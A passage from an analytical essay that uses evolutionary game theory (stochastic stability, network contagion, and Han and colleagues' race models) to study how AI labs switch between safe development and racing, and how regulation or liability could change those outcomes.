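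If each of the five labs revises its choice once a quarter, the group makes 20 revisions a year. At that rate, all-safe lasts about 11 years before a majority is racing, and all-racing lasts about 85 years before a majority is safe. Once three labs are safe, the group still returns to racing 60% of the time. Going from all-racing to all-safe takes about 226 years on average, compared with 12 years for the reverse.

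These figures are very sensitive to the mistake rate:

| Mistake rate | All-safe until a majority is racing | All-racing until a majority is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 220 years | about 8,700 years |
| 5% | 11 years | 85 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 14 years |

The waits are proportional to the time between revisions. If labs reconsidered monthly instead of quarterly, every wait would be a third as long, or about 4 and 28 years at 5%.

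Waiting times grow roughly exponentially with the number of labs, because more mistakes must accumulate faster than labs correct them. With a 5% mistake rate and quarterly revisions, two labs change convention about every five years. Eleven labs take about 82 years to go from all-safe to all-racing and about 560,000 years to go back. Fifty labs take about 190 million years and 5 × 10²⁸ years, respectively.

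Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, give the rate of this growth. In a large population, each additional player multiplies the chance of a switch by about

(ε/a)^a × ((1 − ε)/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

where a is the share of players who have to err. In the running game, a is 1/3 for leaving all-safe and 2/3 for leaving all-racing. At a mistake rate of 5%, the multipliers are 0.67 and 0.25, so each added lab makes safety last about one and a half times as long and a race about four times as long.

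### Whether the long run ever arrives

A regulator can't use a prediction that takes 190 million years to come true. Ellison raised this problem in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), published the same year as the original models, pointing out that describing play over a finite period requires knowing how fast the process converges. He found that history largely determines what people play in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Convergence can be much faster if players deal only with a few neighbours. Arieli and Young, in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, find that when each player's choices are subject to separate shocks, convergence time can grow exponentially with the population, even in games with very simple payoffs.

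Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four horizons. In the short run, a group has little chance to leave its starting point, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run it may reach an equilibrium, but the starting point determines which one. The starting point stops mattering only in the "ultralong run", when shocks move the group back and forth between equilibria often enough. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's "long-run equilibrium" is a prediction about this last horizon.

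For the five labs, the third and fourth horizons are far apart. If two labs are safe and three race, they reach all-racing after about 16 revisions, or ten months, while a switch of convention takes years or decades. But the objection is weaker for labs that are already racing, since they start where the theory predicts they will spend most of their time. The relevant wait is the time to leave the convention that the theory does not select, which is about 11 years for five labs.

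In large groups, even this shorter wait can be too long to matter in practice. Binmore and Samuelson report Ellison's calculation for a population of 100 in which a switch takes 33 mistakes. Halving the mistake rate makes the Kandori–Mailath–Rob model take 2³³ (more than 8 billion) times as long to converge. For the five labs, two mistakes are enough to end the safety convention, so halving the rate makes the wait for that switch at most about four times as long.

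Kandori, Mailath and Rob suggested that their model suits small populations best. Sandholm and Pauzner object that its other assumptions suit large ones, because players are more likely to look only at current payoffs and treat rivals as anonymous when there are many of them. Five labs know each other and may think ahead. When two of its rivals are safe, a racing lab that joins them earns 5 instead of 6 for now, but gives the group a two-in-five chance of reaching all-safe, where it would earn 10. A patient lab might deliberately accept that loss. Having few labs therefore makes the long run reachable, but it also makes it less certain that the model describes how labs behave.

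### When large groups switch quickly

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, show that even a large, well-mixed population can change convention quickly. Under logit choice, the wait grows exponentially with the number of players if noise is below a critical level, but above that level it stays within a limit that holds for any number of players. With an initial error rate of about 5%, they put the wait at around 20 to 50 periods, where each player revises once per period on average.

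The running game is just on the fast side of this divide. Suppose a very large industry of logit labs starts out all-safe, and each lab errs 5% of the time when all its rivals are safe. Soon about 5% of labs are racing. This reduces what a safe lab would lose by racing, so the mistake rate rises to 7.6%. Once 7.6% of labs are racing, the rate rises to 9.3%, and it keeps rising. Each round of mistakes makes the next more likely, so the industry can shift to racing without an unlikely coincidence. A majority is racing after about 13 revisions per lab, or a little over three years if labs revise quarterly.

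If the initial mistake rate were 4% instead, the drift would stop with about 9% of labs racing, and from there the wait would again grow exponentially with the number of labs. Uniform mistakes do not become more frequent as more labs race, which is why fifty labs with a uniform rate of 5% could stay safe for 190 million years. Whether the long run is relevant therefore depends on how mistake rates change as a convention weakens, as well as how high they are when it is intact.

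Kreindler and Young add that fixed differences between players can have the same effect as noisy choices. So even labs that never err could abandon a convention quickly if they value speed somewhat differently, starting with those that value it most.

More frequent mistakes make a convention change sooner, but they usually also weaken the selection of one convention over the other. *Noisy Convention Selection with Local Interaction*, a simulation study, finds both effects. In the five-lab chain, raising the mistake rate from 5% to 10% shortens every wait for a change but doubles the share of time that a majority of labs is safe.

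### Growth, entry and exit

All these calculations hold the number of labs fixed. Sandholm and Pauzner let the population grow and find that history can then matter forever. In their model, all players, including newcomers, adopt a best reply in every period, apart from mistakes.

As the population grows, a switch needs more mistakes and becomes less likely. Switches eventually stop if their probability falls fast enough. If the chance of a switch in period t is 1/t, the chances add up to infinity over time and switches never stop. If it is 1/t², the sum is finite, so there are no more switches after some date. Because the chance of a switch falls exponentially with population size, growth in proportion to the logarithm of time is enough to bring it down to levels like 1/t².

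With the running payoffs and a mistake rate of 5%, Sandholm and Pauzner's formulas give three cases. If the population grows without limit but more slowly than 0.73 × ln t, it keeps switching between conventions forever, but eventually spends nearly all its time racing. If it grows at a rate between 0.73 × ln t and 2.52 × ln t, it eventually settles on racing for good. If it grows faster than 2.52 × ln t, it also settles for good, but may do so on either convention. This last threshold is very low, since a population growing at 2.52 × ln t would have only 15 players after 400 periods and 35 after a million.

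Sandholm and Pauzner also prove that, with growth of this form or faster, the chance of never leaving the first convention approaches one as mistakes become rarer. They write that a convention may follow from "a precedent set by a small but fundamental advance guard". The practices of the first few labs could then outlast the conditions that produced them. If the number of labs levels off, however, switches between conventions never stop completely. In the theorem's finite version, history determines which convention holds unless the period of interest is more than exponentially long relative to the population. For fifty labs with uniform mistakes, almost any period a regulator could care about is short enough, but for five labs a few decades may be too long.

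Mistakes could become rarer as the labs gain experience, with an effect similar to that of adding labs. In the five-lab chain, the chance of a collapse is proportional to ε² and the chance of a recovery to ε³. If ε falls in proportion to 1/t^0.4, recoveries eventually stop but collapses do not, so the labs end up racing permanently. If ε falls faster than 1/√t, the labs can become stuck in either convention.

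New labs can also disturb an industry if they arrive with their own habits. Suppose a sixth lab joins five safe ones and races. Each incumbent still has four safe rivals out of five, so it stays safe. But if one incumbent races by mistake before the newcomer adapts, the remaining safe labs have only three safe rivals out of five and want to race. The newcomer's racing therefore counts as one of the two mistakes needed to bring the group to its tipping point.

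Sandholm and Pauzner note that entrants who choose independently amount to a new source of mistakes. Suppose that about once a year a newcomer replaces one of the five labs and is equally likely to choose safety or racing. The group then makes about 21 choices a year instead of 20, and the share of wrong ones rises from 5% to 7.1%. This cuts the average life of a safety convention from 11 years to about 6, and the wait for a race to give way to a safe majority from 85 years to about 31.

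A lab's exit makes no difference when all labs make the same choice, but it can matter while labs are still adjusting. Suppose one of five labs has just started to race and one of the four safe labs goes out of business. Each remaining safe lab then has two safe rivals out of three, which is exactly the threshold, so safety no longer has a higher payoff than racing.

### When payoffs change first

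The payoffs of AI development may not stay the same for 11 years, let alone 85. Suppose a boom raises the lone racer's payoff from 8 to 12 for one year, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. In that year's 20 revisions, nearly every lab gets at least one turn, and almost all of them switch to racing. When the payoff falls back to 8, all-safe is an equilibrium again, but the labs are now in the racing convention. At a 5% mistake rate, they will take about 85 years on average to reach even a safe majority.

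A temporary rule could have a similarly lasting effect. A fine of 5 on every racing lab would make safety the better choice whatever the others did, and after a year almost all the labs would be choosing safety. Once the fine lapsed, a safe majority would last for about 11 years on average. The effect of the boom lasts longer because ending a race takes more mistakes than ending a safe majority.

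If changes like these occur every few years, they will determine the convention far more often than accumulated independent mistakes will. The counts of mistakes still matter, because they show how long the effect of each change is likely to last. But the stationary distribution for any one set of payoffs will be a poor forecast, because the payoffs will change again before the labs have time to approach it.

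### The chance of a switch before a deadline

A race may also end. If one lab reaches a capability that settles the contest within five years, the relevant measure is the chance that the labs switch conventions before then, rather than the share of time they would have spent racing over many centuries.

Five labs that revise quarterly make 100 revisions in five years. When switches are rare, their timing is close to that of an event with a constant chance per revision, so the probability that a safety convention gives way to a racing majority within that time is roughly

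1 − e^(−100/222) ≈ 0.36

Following the chain revision by revision gives a 35.5% chance that labs that start out safe will have a racing majority at some point before the deadline. They therefore have a 64% chance of avoiding one, even though under the stationary distribution a racing majority is in place 95% of the time. If the labs start out racing, the chance that a majority is ever safe before the deadline is only 5.4%.

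An uncertain deadline changes the result slightly. If the race has the same chance of ending after every revision and lasts five years on average, the probability that safety collapses before the race ends is about 30%.

The liability variant swaps the numbers of mistakes, and therefore also swaps the two five-year figures. The chance that safety collapses falls from 35.5% to 5.4%, and the chance that a race gives way to a safe majority rises from 5.4% to 35.5%. Liability is thus likely to keep the labs safe until the deadline if it is introduced while they are still safe, but if they have already begun to race, it probably won't produce a safe majority by then.

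A higher mistake rate makes the initial convention less likely to last. At a rate of 10%, a safety convention in the running game has a 77% chance of giving way to a racing majority within five years. These figures also assume that payoffs stay the same as the deadline approaches. A lab that expects the contest to end next quarter would suffer from its rivals' response for less time, so it may find racing more attractive just when a lapse by one lab would be hardest to reverse.

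## Who competes with whom, and why the network matters

The examples so far mostly assume that every lab competes with every other. If each lab has only a few rivals, the number of mistakes needed to change the convention can depend more on how the labs are connected than on how many labs there are.

### A ring and a star

Suppose the labs form a ring, and each competes only with its two neighbours. The payoffs of the running game stay the same, so a lab chooses safety only if at least two thirds of its rivals are safe, which here means both neighbours.

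If one lab in a safe ring races by mistake, it wants to return to safety because both its neighbours are safe, but each of them now has a racing rival and wants to race. With probability 2/3, one of the neighbours revises first and starts racing. The two adjacent racers then give each other a reason to continue, and the labs on either side of them follow one by one until the whole ring is racing. A single mistake can do this regardless of the ring's size.

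Returning from racing to safety is much harder, because two adjacent racers never switch back unless one of them errs. At least one lab in every adjacent pair therefore has to choose safety by mistake, which requires mistakes by half of the labs (three if there are five).

In a star, one central lab competes with all the others, and each outer lab competes only with the centre. If the centre races by mistake, every outer lab sees its only rival racing. With four outer labs, the race takes hold once two have switched, because only half of the centre's rivals are then safe. The probability that two switch before the centre corrects itself is 4/5 × 3/4, or 3/5. If the centre instead becomes safe by mistake during a race, three outer labs must switch before it changes back for safety to take hold, and the probability of that is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 2/5.

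One mistake by the centre can therefore switch a star network from either convention to the other, and both conventions are stochastically stable. As mistakes become rare, the five labs spend 60% of the time racing and 40% playing safe. Hwang and colleagues credit Jackson and Watts (2002) with the general point that a network's structure can drastically change which states are stochastically stable.

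The table compares the three arrangements for five labs that revise one at a time. The mistake counts are for the running game, and the last two columns assume a 5% mistake rate.

| Who competes with whom | Mistakes to start a race | Mistakes to end one | Time with a safe majority, running game | The same, liability variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab with every other | 2 | 3 | 5% | 95% |
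| Ring | 1 | 3 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Star | 1 | 1 | 35% | 65% |

The ring strengthens whichever convention is risk-dominant, while the star weakens it. Liability is also much less effective in a star, where the central lab's behaviour matters more. If the central lab were always safe, each outer lab would be safe 95% of the time. When all five labs compete with each other, having one lab that is always safe only makes the other four as likely to all be safe as to all race.

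### What spreads, and how fast

Ellison introduced the ring in 1993 to address the very long waits in large well-mixed populations. His players choose best replies and make independent mistakes with the same small probability ε. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives the result for players with k neighbours on each side. The risk-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable one if the ring has more than (k + 1)² players, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of order 1/ε^k, however large the ring is.

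If labs make mistakes 5% of the time and each revises its choice quarterly, a ring of five labs that all start out safe has a racing majority after about 35 revisions in total, or less than two years, compared with 11 years if all five compete with each other. A ring of fifty takes roughly a year, compared with about 190 million years if all fifty compete with each other. The larger ring is faster than the smaller one because more labs can make the first mistake and several stretches of racing grow at once.

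The ring speeds up recoveries in the same way when safe is risk-dominant. Under the liability variant, one safe neighbour is enough to make safety a lab's best reply. Five racing labs on a ring then have about a 96% chance of reaching a safe majority within five years, compared with 35.5% if each lab competes with all the others. How quickly a new liability rule could end a race therefore depends heavily on how many rivals each lab responds to.

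Local competition also makes the prediction less sensitive to how likely each kind of mistake is. Weidenholzer reports an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that, when an option can spread from a small cluster, changing the mistake rates makes little difference in a large enough population. Safety prevailed among five fully connected labs when labs chose safety by mistake with probability ε and raced by mistake with probability ε². On a ring of five with the same rates, safety collapses after one lab races by mistake, which has probability ε², but recovers only after three labs choose safety by mistake, which has probability ε³. Since ε² is much larger than ε³ when ε is small, racing still prevails.

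On some local networks, a single mistake cannot spread. On a grid where each lab has four neighbours, a lab will race only if more than a third of its neighbours do, and a lone racer is only a quarter of them. But if two diagonally adjacent labs race by mistake, the two labs that neighbour both will race too, and the resulting square of four racers can sustain itself. Each further mistake at the square's edge can then add a new row of racers. Ellison later showed that the risk-dominant convention still prevails on such a grid, after a wait of order 1/ε² regardless of the grid's size.

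Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asks when an option can spread without further mistakes. In his infinite population, a finite group adopts the option, and everyone then chooses best replies. Each network has a contagion threshold, and an option spreads from some finite group to everyone only if the share of neighbours who must use it before a player adopts it is no higher than this threshold. In the running game, that share is about a third for racing and two thirds for safety. Under the liability variant, it is 40% for safety.

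| Network | Contagion threshold | Racing spreads in the running game | Safety spreads under liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Grid, four neighbours | 1/4 | no | no |
| Grid, eight neighbours | 3/8 | yes | no |

Morris proves that no network has a threshold above one half. In the running game, therefore, a small group's caution cannot spread through a large industry by best replies alone, whatever the network. On the eight-neighbour grid, liability would have to cut the lone racer's payoff to about 3.3, rather than 4, before safety could spread.

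A group of safe labs may still protect itself. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. If the safe labs form a group that is at least 2/3-cohesive, none of them has a reason to race, even if every lab outside does. Four labs that each compete with the other three and with one outside lab would meet this condition, because three quarters of each lab's rivals are in the group. Safety and racing could then coexist until mistakes inside the group broke it up.

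Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, find that when players follow a logit rule with little noise, a new option spreads quickly where connections are local, and players with many connections slow it down. A companion note, *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, contrasts slow convergence on well-connected networks, such as random ones, with fast convergence on poorly connected, low-dimensional ones, such as grids. Diseases spread in the reverse pattern because one infected contact can be enough to pass on a disease, whereas a lab with many rivals will not change its choice just because one of them has.

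Convergence can be fast without contagion. Morris describes a result of Young's in which convergence is fast if every player belongs to a small, close-knit group, even if the groups have no links to each other. Fifty labs divided into ten separate groups of five would be an example. With uniform mistakes at 5%, each safe group would last about 11 years on average before a majority of its members raced, because two mistakes within the group are enough to cause this.

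Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, derive limits on the waiting time that do not depend on the network, provided the new option has a large enough payoff advantage and players' choices are noisy enough. Network structure therefore matters most when labs rarely depart from their best replies. If they depart often, even a well-connected industry can change quickly, as the earlier logit example of a large industry showed.

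The ring and the well-mixed population favour the same convention when there are only two options, but they can favour different ones when there are three, as Weidenholzer shows with an example of Young's. The earlier three-option game with a partial safety standard is another example. In a large well-mixed industry, the partial standard served as a stepping stone that made full safety the only stochastically stable convention. On a ring, one racer can move the labs from full safety to racing, one partial lab can move them from racing to the partial standard, and one fully safe lab can move them from the partial standard back to full safety, each with probability 2/3. As mistakes become rare, the labs rotate through the three conventions in that order and spend a third of the time in each.

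### Choosing partners or moving away

All these results assume a fixed network. But a safe lab might prefer to avoid racers rather than imitate them, and the payoff-dominant convention can then prevail.

In Ely's *Local Conventions*, players choose where to play as well as what to play. Weidenholzer describes a version with two locations, where each player earns the average payoff from the others at its location. Suppose all the labs are racing in one market and earning 4. If one of them moves by mistake to the empty market and adopts safe practices there, any lab that joins it and does the same will earn 10. The rest follow as they revise their choices, so one mistake is enough to end the race. Starting another race takes mistakes by about a third of the labs, because the others gain nothing by joining a lone racer in an empty market.

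Limits on movement weaken this result. In a model by Anwar that Weidenholzer also covers, each location has a maximum capacity. With the payoffs from the running example, safety prevails in one market and racing in the other if one market can hold more than two thirds of all the labs. Otherwise, labs race in both.

Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that players make mistakes. His players move between "towns", and if play settles down, it settles on an efficient convention. The model assumes that each possible convention is already in use in some town at the start. A safe market would therefore have to exist before labs could move to it, whereas in Ely's model a mistake can create one.

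Goyal and Vega-Redondo let players choose individual partners and pay for each link. In Weidenholzer's simplified version, a player earns the total payoff from the links it pays for. If links are nearly free, everyone links to everyone, and racing prevails as in a well-mixed population. If links have a moderate cost, a safe lab will not pay to link to a racer, because it would earn 0 from the interaction, but racers still pay to link to each other. With the running example's payoffs, safety prevails in a large population once a link costs more than 2, which is half of what a racer earns from another racer.

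The result also depends on how players form links. Jackson and Watts assume that players choose their links and strategies separately, and that both players pay for a link. Low link costs again favour the risk-dominant convention, but with high costs both conventions are stochastically stable. Staudigl and Weidenholzer find that limiting the number of links can help the payoff-dominant convention, because a player who can have only a few partners will avoid bad ones.

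Partner choice describes cooperation between labs better than it describes competition. A safe lab can refuse to share research or security information with a racer, but it cannot stop the racer from taking its customers. To move away from the racer, a safe lab would also need a market that the racer cannot serve on the same terms, such as one where buyers demand proof of testing. If most of a lone racer's payoff of 8 comes from customers it takes from safe labs, excluding it from joint projects will not change its choice.

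### Simulated races on unequal networks

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) simulates an AI race on several kinds of network. Each developer starts with a randomly chosen strategy, either always safe or always unsafe, and adds up its payoffs from races against each neighbour. A randomly chosen developer then compares itself with a random neighbour and may copy it under the pairwise imitation rule, with an intensity of selection of 1.

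The fully connected population had 100 developers, and a square lattice had 1,024 with four neighbours each. The other networks had 1,000 developers with four links on average and were scale-free, meaning that most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many. The simulations covered short races of 100 rounds and long ones of a million, and varied the speed advantage of unsafe developers, the risk of disaster and the chance of being caught. For the scale-free networks, each result is an average over 25 runs on each of ten networks.

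Neither the lattice nor a version with eight neighbours changed the amount of unsafe development much. In short races, scale-free networks reduced it across a wide range of risk levels, including many where safety would have been better for everyone but unsafe development took over in a fully connected population. The reduction was larger when a hub's neighbours were often linked to each other. Unsafe development remained a problem at some of these risk levels, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulation there. In long races with a low risk of disaster, where unsafe development is beneficial in their model, scale-free networks increased it, and occasionally did so even at risk levels where safety would have been better.

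The lattice result is compatible with Ellison's. A regular network mainly changes how long a switch takes, while Cimpeanu and colleagues measured which option was in use at the end. The developers in their simulations also never make mistakes, so a strategy that dies out cannot return. The simulations therefore show which strategy tends to take over from a random mixture, not which one is stochastically stable.

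The benefit of unequal networks depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across its neighbours. In the running game, a hub with 20 safe neighbours would earn 200 in total by being safe and 160 by racing. Neighbours with two or three links could earn far less than either total, so they copy the hub. Once they copy a racing hub, its total falls to 80, but a safe hub keeps its 200. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit almost disappeared.

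They also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the most connected ones, the hubs. In short races where safety was the better outcome for everyone, unsafe development fell sharply as the hubs became safe and more slowly after that. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone safe in most runs. In a fully connected population, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

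### Which network real labs are in

Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure what network connects real AI developers. The answer may differ for each kind of link:

- **Customers.** Labs that sell general-purpose systems to the same buyers all compete with each other. Competition becomes more local if labs specialise by country, industry or type of product.
- **Staff.** People who move between labs carry knowledge of what worked elsewhere, so these links affect whom a lab copies more than what it earns.
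- **Investors and compute suppliers.** A cloud company or chipmaker that serves several labs is not choosing between safe and racing itself, but it can influence all of them at once. If it made safety testing a condition of supply, it would act much like an always-safe centre of a star. If it pressed them all to release early, the result would be a common shock.

The simulations assume that developers copy only the rivals they compete with. Labs probably see much more of the industry than that, which can change the outcome. Weidenholzer describes a model he developed with Alós-Ferrer in which each player on a ring copies the highest earner it can see. Suppose three neighbouring labs in a racing industry become safe. The middle one earns 10, while the racers next to the group earn 6. If those racers can see the middle lab, two places away, they copy it and safety spreads round the ring, but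 if they see only their immediate neighbours, nobody in view earns more than they do and they keep racing. With the wider view, safety is the only stochastically stable convention in a ring of more than nine labs. This result requires labs to copy what they see instead of working out best replies, and to see their rivals' full payoffs, including the benefit of avoiding accidents.

A network of 1,000 nodes is a poor model of a handful of frontier labs. If there are five labs, each has at most four rivals, so none can be a hub with dozens of links. The simulations better fit the wider population of AI developers, including the many companies that build products on a few frontier models, though it is unclear whether smaller developers copy the safety practices of the large ones.

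Among a few labs, inequality is more likely to mean that one lab matters more to the others than the rest do. Suppose each of the other labs gives this leader's choice a weight w and splits the rest equally among its other rivals. A leader that races alone can draw the others into a race if w is above one third, because the safe share they see then falls below two thirds. A leader that is safe alone can draw them out of a race only if w is at least two thirds. A leader with half the weight could therefore start a race by itself but not end one. Under the liability variant, the threshold for starting a race rises to 60% and the threshold for ending one falls to 40%, so the same leader could end a race by itself but not start one.

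## Evolutionary models of the AI race

The payoffs in the running game are illustrative. A family of models by The Anh Han of Teesside University and co-authors derives such payoffs from features of the race, such as how much safety slows a lab down and how likely a disaster is. The labs then copy one another under the pairwise imitation rule. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 preprint, presents the basic version and gives definite advice about when to regulate. Much of that advice depends on whom a disaster harms and how many labs are in the race.

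### A race in rounds

Two labs compete to finish a project that takes W rounds of safe work. In each round, a safe lab pays a cost c and advances at speed 1. A racing lab pays nothing and advances at a higher speed s, so it needs only W/s rounds. The labs share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which the labs split if they finish together.

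A racing lab may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this is p_r if the lab races in every round and p_r/2 if it races in half of them. Others may also find out that the lab is racing, with probability p_fo in each round. If they do, the lab earns nothing in that round and a safe rival takes the whole market.

Each lab follows one of three strategies throughout: always safe, always unsafe (racing in every round), or conditionally safe, which means starting out safe and then copying its rival's move from the previous round. The population has 100 labs that meet in pairs, and mistakes are very rare. In most examples, c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000.

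### Short races

A race is short if the prize is much larger than the revenue along the way. Over 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per round, compared with a market of 4. If we ignore the market, a lab's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is safe | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Lab races | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) |

The factor s appears because a racing lab finishes sooner, which spreads the prize over fewer rounds. A safe lab gets nothing against a racing one because it always comes second.

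Labs earn more if all are safe than if all race when 1 > s(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/s. Safety is risk-dominant when its two payoffs add up to more than racing's two, which requires 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and his co-authors call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, and the range in between the dilemma zone, where labs would be better off safe but end up racing. They recommend regulation only in the dilemma zone.

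The payoff matrix also implies a boundary that they do not draw. All-safe is an equilibrium only if a lone racer earns less than a safe lab among safe labs. This requires 1 > 2s(1 − p_r), so p_r must be above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 at s = 1.5. The dilemma zone therefore contains two different games:

| Setback risk at s = 1.5 | Labs earn most if all | Type of game | What prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
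| below 0.33 | race | racing is dominant, and best for the labs | racing |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | are safe | prisoner's dilemma | racing |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | are safe | coordination game, racing risk-dominant | racing |
| above 0.78 | are safe | coordination game, safe risk-dominant | safety |

The prisoner's dilemma takes up three quarters of the dilemma zone whatever the speed gain, and the running game falls in the other quarter. The model reproduces the running game when s(1 − p_r) is 0.4, which at s = 1.5 means a setback risk of about 73%. If we rescale the payoffs so that two safe labs earn 10 each, they match the running game's payoffs of 10, 0, 8 and 4 exactly. The liability variant cannot arise in this model, because a lone racer always earns twice as much as a racer facing another racer.

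A temporary rule could have a lasting effect in the coordination game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma racing returns as soon as the rule lapses. With 100 labs, a setback risk of 73% and an intensity of selection of 0.1 (one of the values in the preprint), a lone racer in a safe population has about a 1-in-70-million chance of winning over everyone else. Racing still prevails in the stationary distribution, because a lone safe lab's chance in a racing population is only about 1 in 7 × 10³⁰. But if a regulator once got all the labs to be safe, they would be unlikely to return to racing for a long time.

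### Whose losses count

Han and his co-authors measure social welfare by the average payoff of the labs. The innovation zone is therefore the range where racing is best for the labs, though not necessarily for anyone else. If outsiders lose K times as much as the lab from each setback, racing is better overall only if p_r is below (1 − 1/s)/(1 + K). With K = 9, the boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.033, while the labs' own incentives stay the same. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a summary of this research, Han (2023) warns that strict rules introduced too early could stifle innovation. In most of the innovation zone, that warning applies only if setbacks do little harm to outsiders.

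The innovation zone also depends on averaging payoffs per round. This suits a lab that goes straight from one product race to the next, since finishing early frees it to start again. For a one-time contest, it may make more sense to count the prize per race, which removes the factor s. All-safe is then better for the labs at any positive risk, so no innovation zone remains unless the labs are impatient. All-safe is an equilibrium above a risk of one half and risk-dominant above two thirds.

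The preprint includes a robustness check with shared disasters, in which a racing lab's setback also destroys part or all of a safe rival's payoff. The short-race boundaries do not change. This result was almost guaranteed, because a safe lab that meets a racer has already lost the prize and can lose only its small market revenue. When both labs race, each still suffers only from its own setback.

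A stricter test would let a setback at either racing lab destroy both labs' payoffs. If setbacks are independent, two racing labs keep their payoffs with probability (1 − p_r)². At s = 1.5, all-safe then becomes better for the labs at a risk of 0.18 instead of 0.33, and risk-dominant at 0.71 instead of 0.78. It still becomes an equilibrium only at 0.67, because a lone racer faces the same risk as before. The main effect of sharing losses is to widen the range of risk in which labs race against their own interests.

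Detection has almost no effect on a lab's behaviour in a short race, since a lab that is caught loses one round's revenue but keeps the same chance of winning the prize. The same is true if the lab also loses its revenue in later rounds. To change behaviour in such a race, a regulator has to affect the speed of development or the prize.

### More than two labs

In the preprint's version with N labs in a single race, one racer beats all the safe labs and takes the whole prize. Labs still earn more if all are safe than if all race once p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but safety prevails under imitation only when p_r is above

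1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The payoffs also imply that all-safe is an equilibrium only above 1 − 1/(Ns). At s = 1.5, this gives:

| Labs in the race | All-safe is an equilibrium above | Safety prevails above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At the 73% setback risk that produces the running game between two labs, five labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If all five are safe, each gets a fifth of the prize, but a lone racer expects the equivalent of two fifths. The view that the AI race is a coordination game is therefore much harder to defend if the frontier labs all compete for one indivisible prize than if they compete in many separate markets.

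The preprint describes its results as robust to the number of labs. The three zones do remain with more labs, but the case for regulation becomes much stronger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. Many of the newer models have only two players, so they cannot show the effect of adding labs. Roussel and colleagues and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both list this as a limitation.

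The size of the population matters less than the number of labs in each race. When labs meet in pairs, Antal and colleagues' condition for finite populations puts the boundary for safety at 0.78 in a population of 100 labs and 0.85 in a population of five. That condition does not depend on the mistake rate, so assuming that mistakes are very rare affects how completely one strategy prevails, but not which one is more common.

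Another assumption is that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises existing models for concentrating on such races and neglecting the social context, such as what users expect. It mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely. If the loser of a two-lab race kept a quarter of the prize, then at s = 1.5 racing would be dominant up to a risk of 0.5, and safety would be dominant above 0.56. Between those values, each lab would want to do the opposite of its rival. There would be no coordination game at any level of risk, and safety would prevail at risks where labs race in the original model.

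### Long races and conditional safety

If the prize is far off, market revenue matters more than winning. Two safe labs each earn b/2 − c per round, while two undetected racing labs each earn b/2 and keep it with probability 1 − p_r. Racing therefore pays the labs more if p_r is below 2c/b, which is the cost of safety as a share of a lab's revenue. With b = 4 and c = 1, this boundary is 0.5.

With no detection, always-safe labs prevail over always-unsafe labs only when the risk is above 0.64, but conditionally safe labs prevail over always-unsafe labs whenever it is above 0.25. When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, labs therefore end up safe even though they would earn more by racing. This is why *To regulate or not* advises that risk-taking may need encouragement in a long race.

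That result owes a lot to one entry in the payoff matrix. When a conditionally safe lab meets an always-unsafe one, it races in every round after the first, and by the definition of setback risk it should face almost the same risk as its rival. The matrix does not charge it for this risk. If we add the charge, conditional safety prevails only above 0.5, exactly where it becomes better for the labs. (The later papers describe the setback as falling on the winner, which might explain the omission, since the conditional lab is always one step behind. But in a long race both labs earn most of their money from the market.)

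Detection can also make the labs too cautious, and this does not depend on the missing charge. If others catch a racing lab in half of all rounds, always-safe labs prevail over always-unsafe ones at any setback risk. When that risk is below 0.33, the labs would earn more by racing, but again only the labs lose from this caution.

Adding labs makes racing more attractive in a long race because the market stays the same size, so each lab earns less but still pays the full cost of safety. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, two labs do better by choosing safety once the risk is above 0.33, but five labs do so only above 0.83. The model leaves out the possibility that a larger industry serves a larger market or shares the cost of safety research.

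In a short race against a racing rival, a conditionally safe lab loses the prize just as an always-safe lab would, because it is safe in the first round, falls behind and never catches up. Copying a rival's racing punishes the rival only if it still has something to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a strategy that starts by racing and then copies its rival, so it does not fall behind in the first round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, this strategy is the most common in the model at a maximum risk of 60%, while conditional safety is the most common at 90%.

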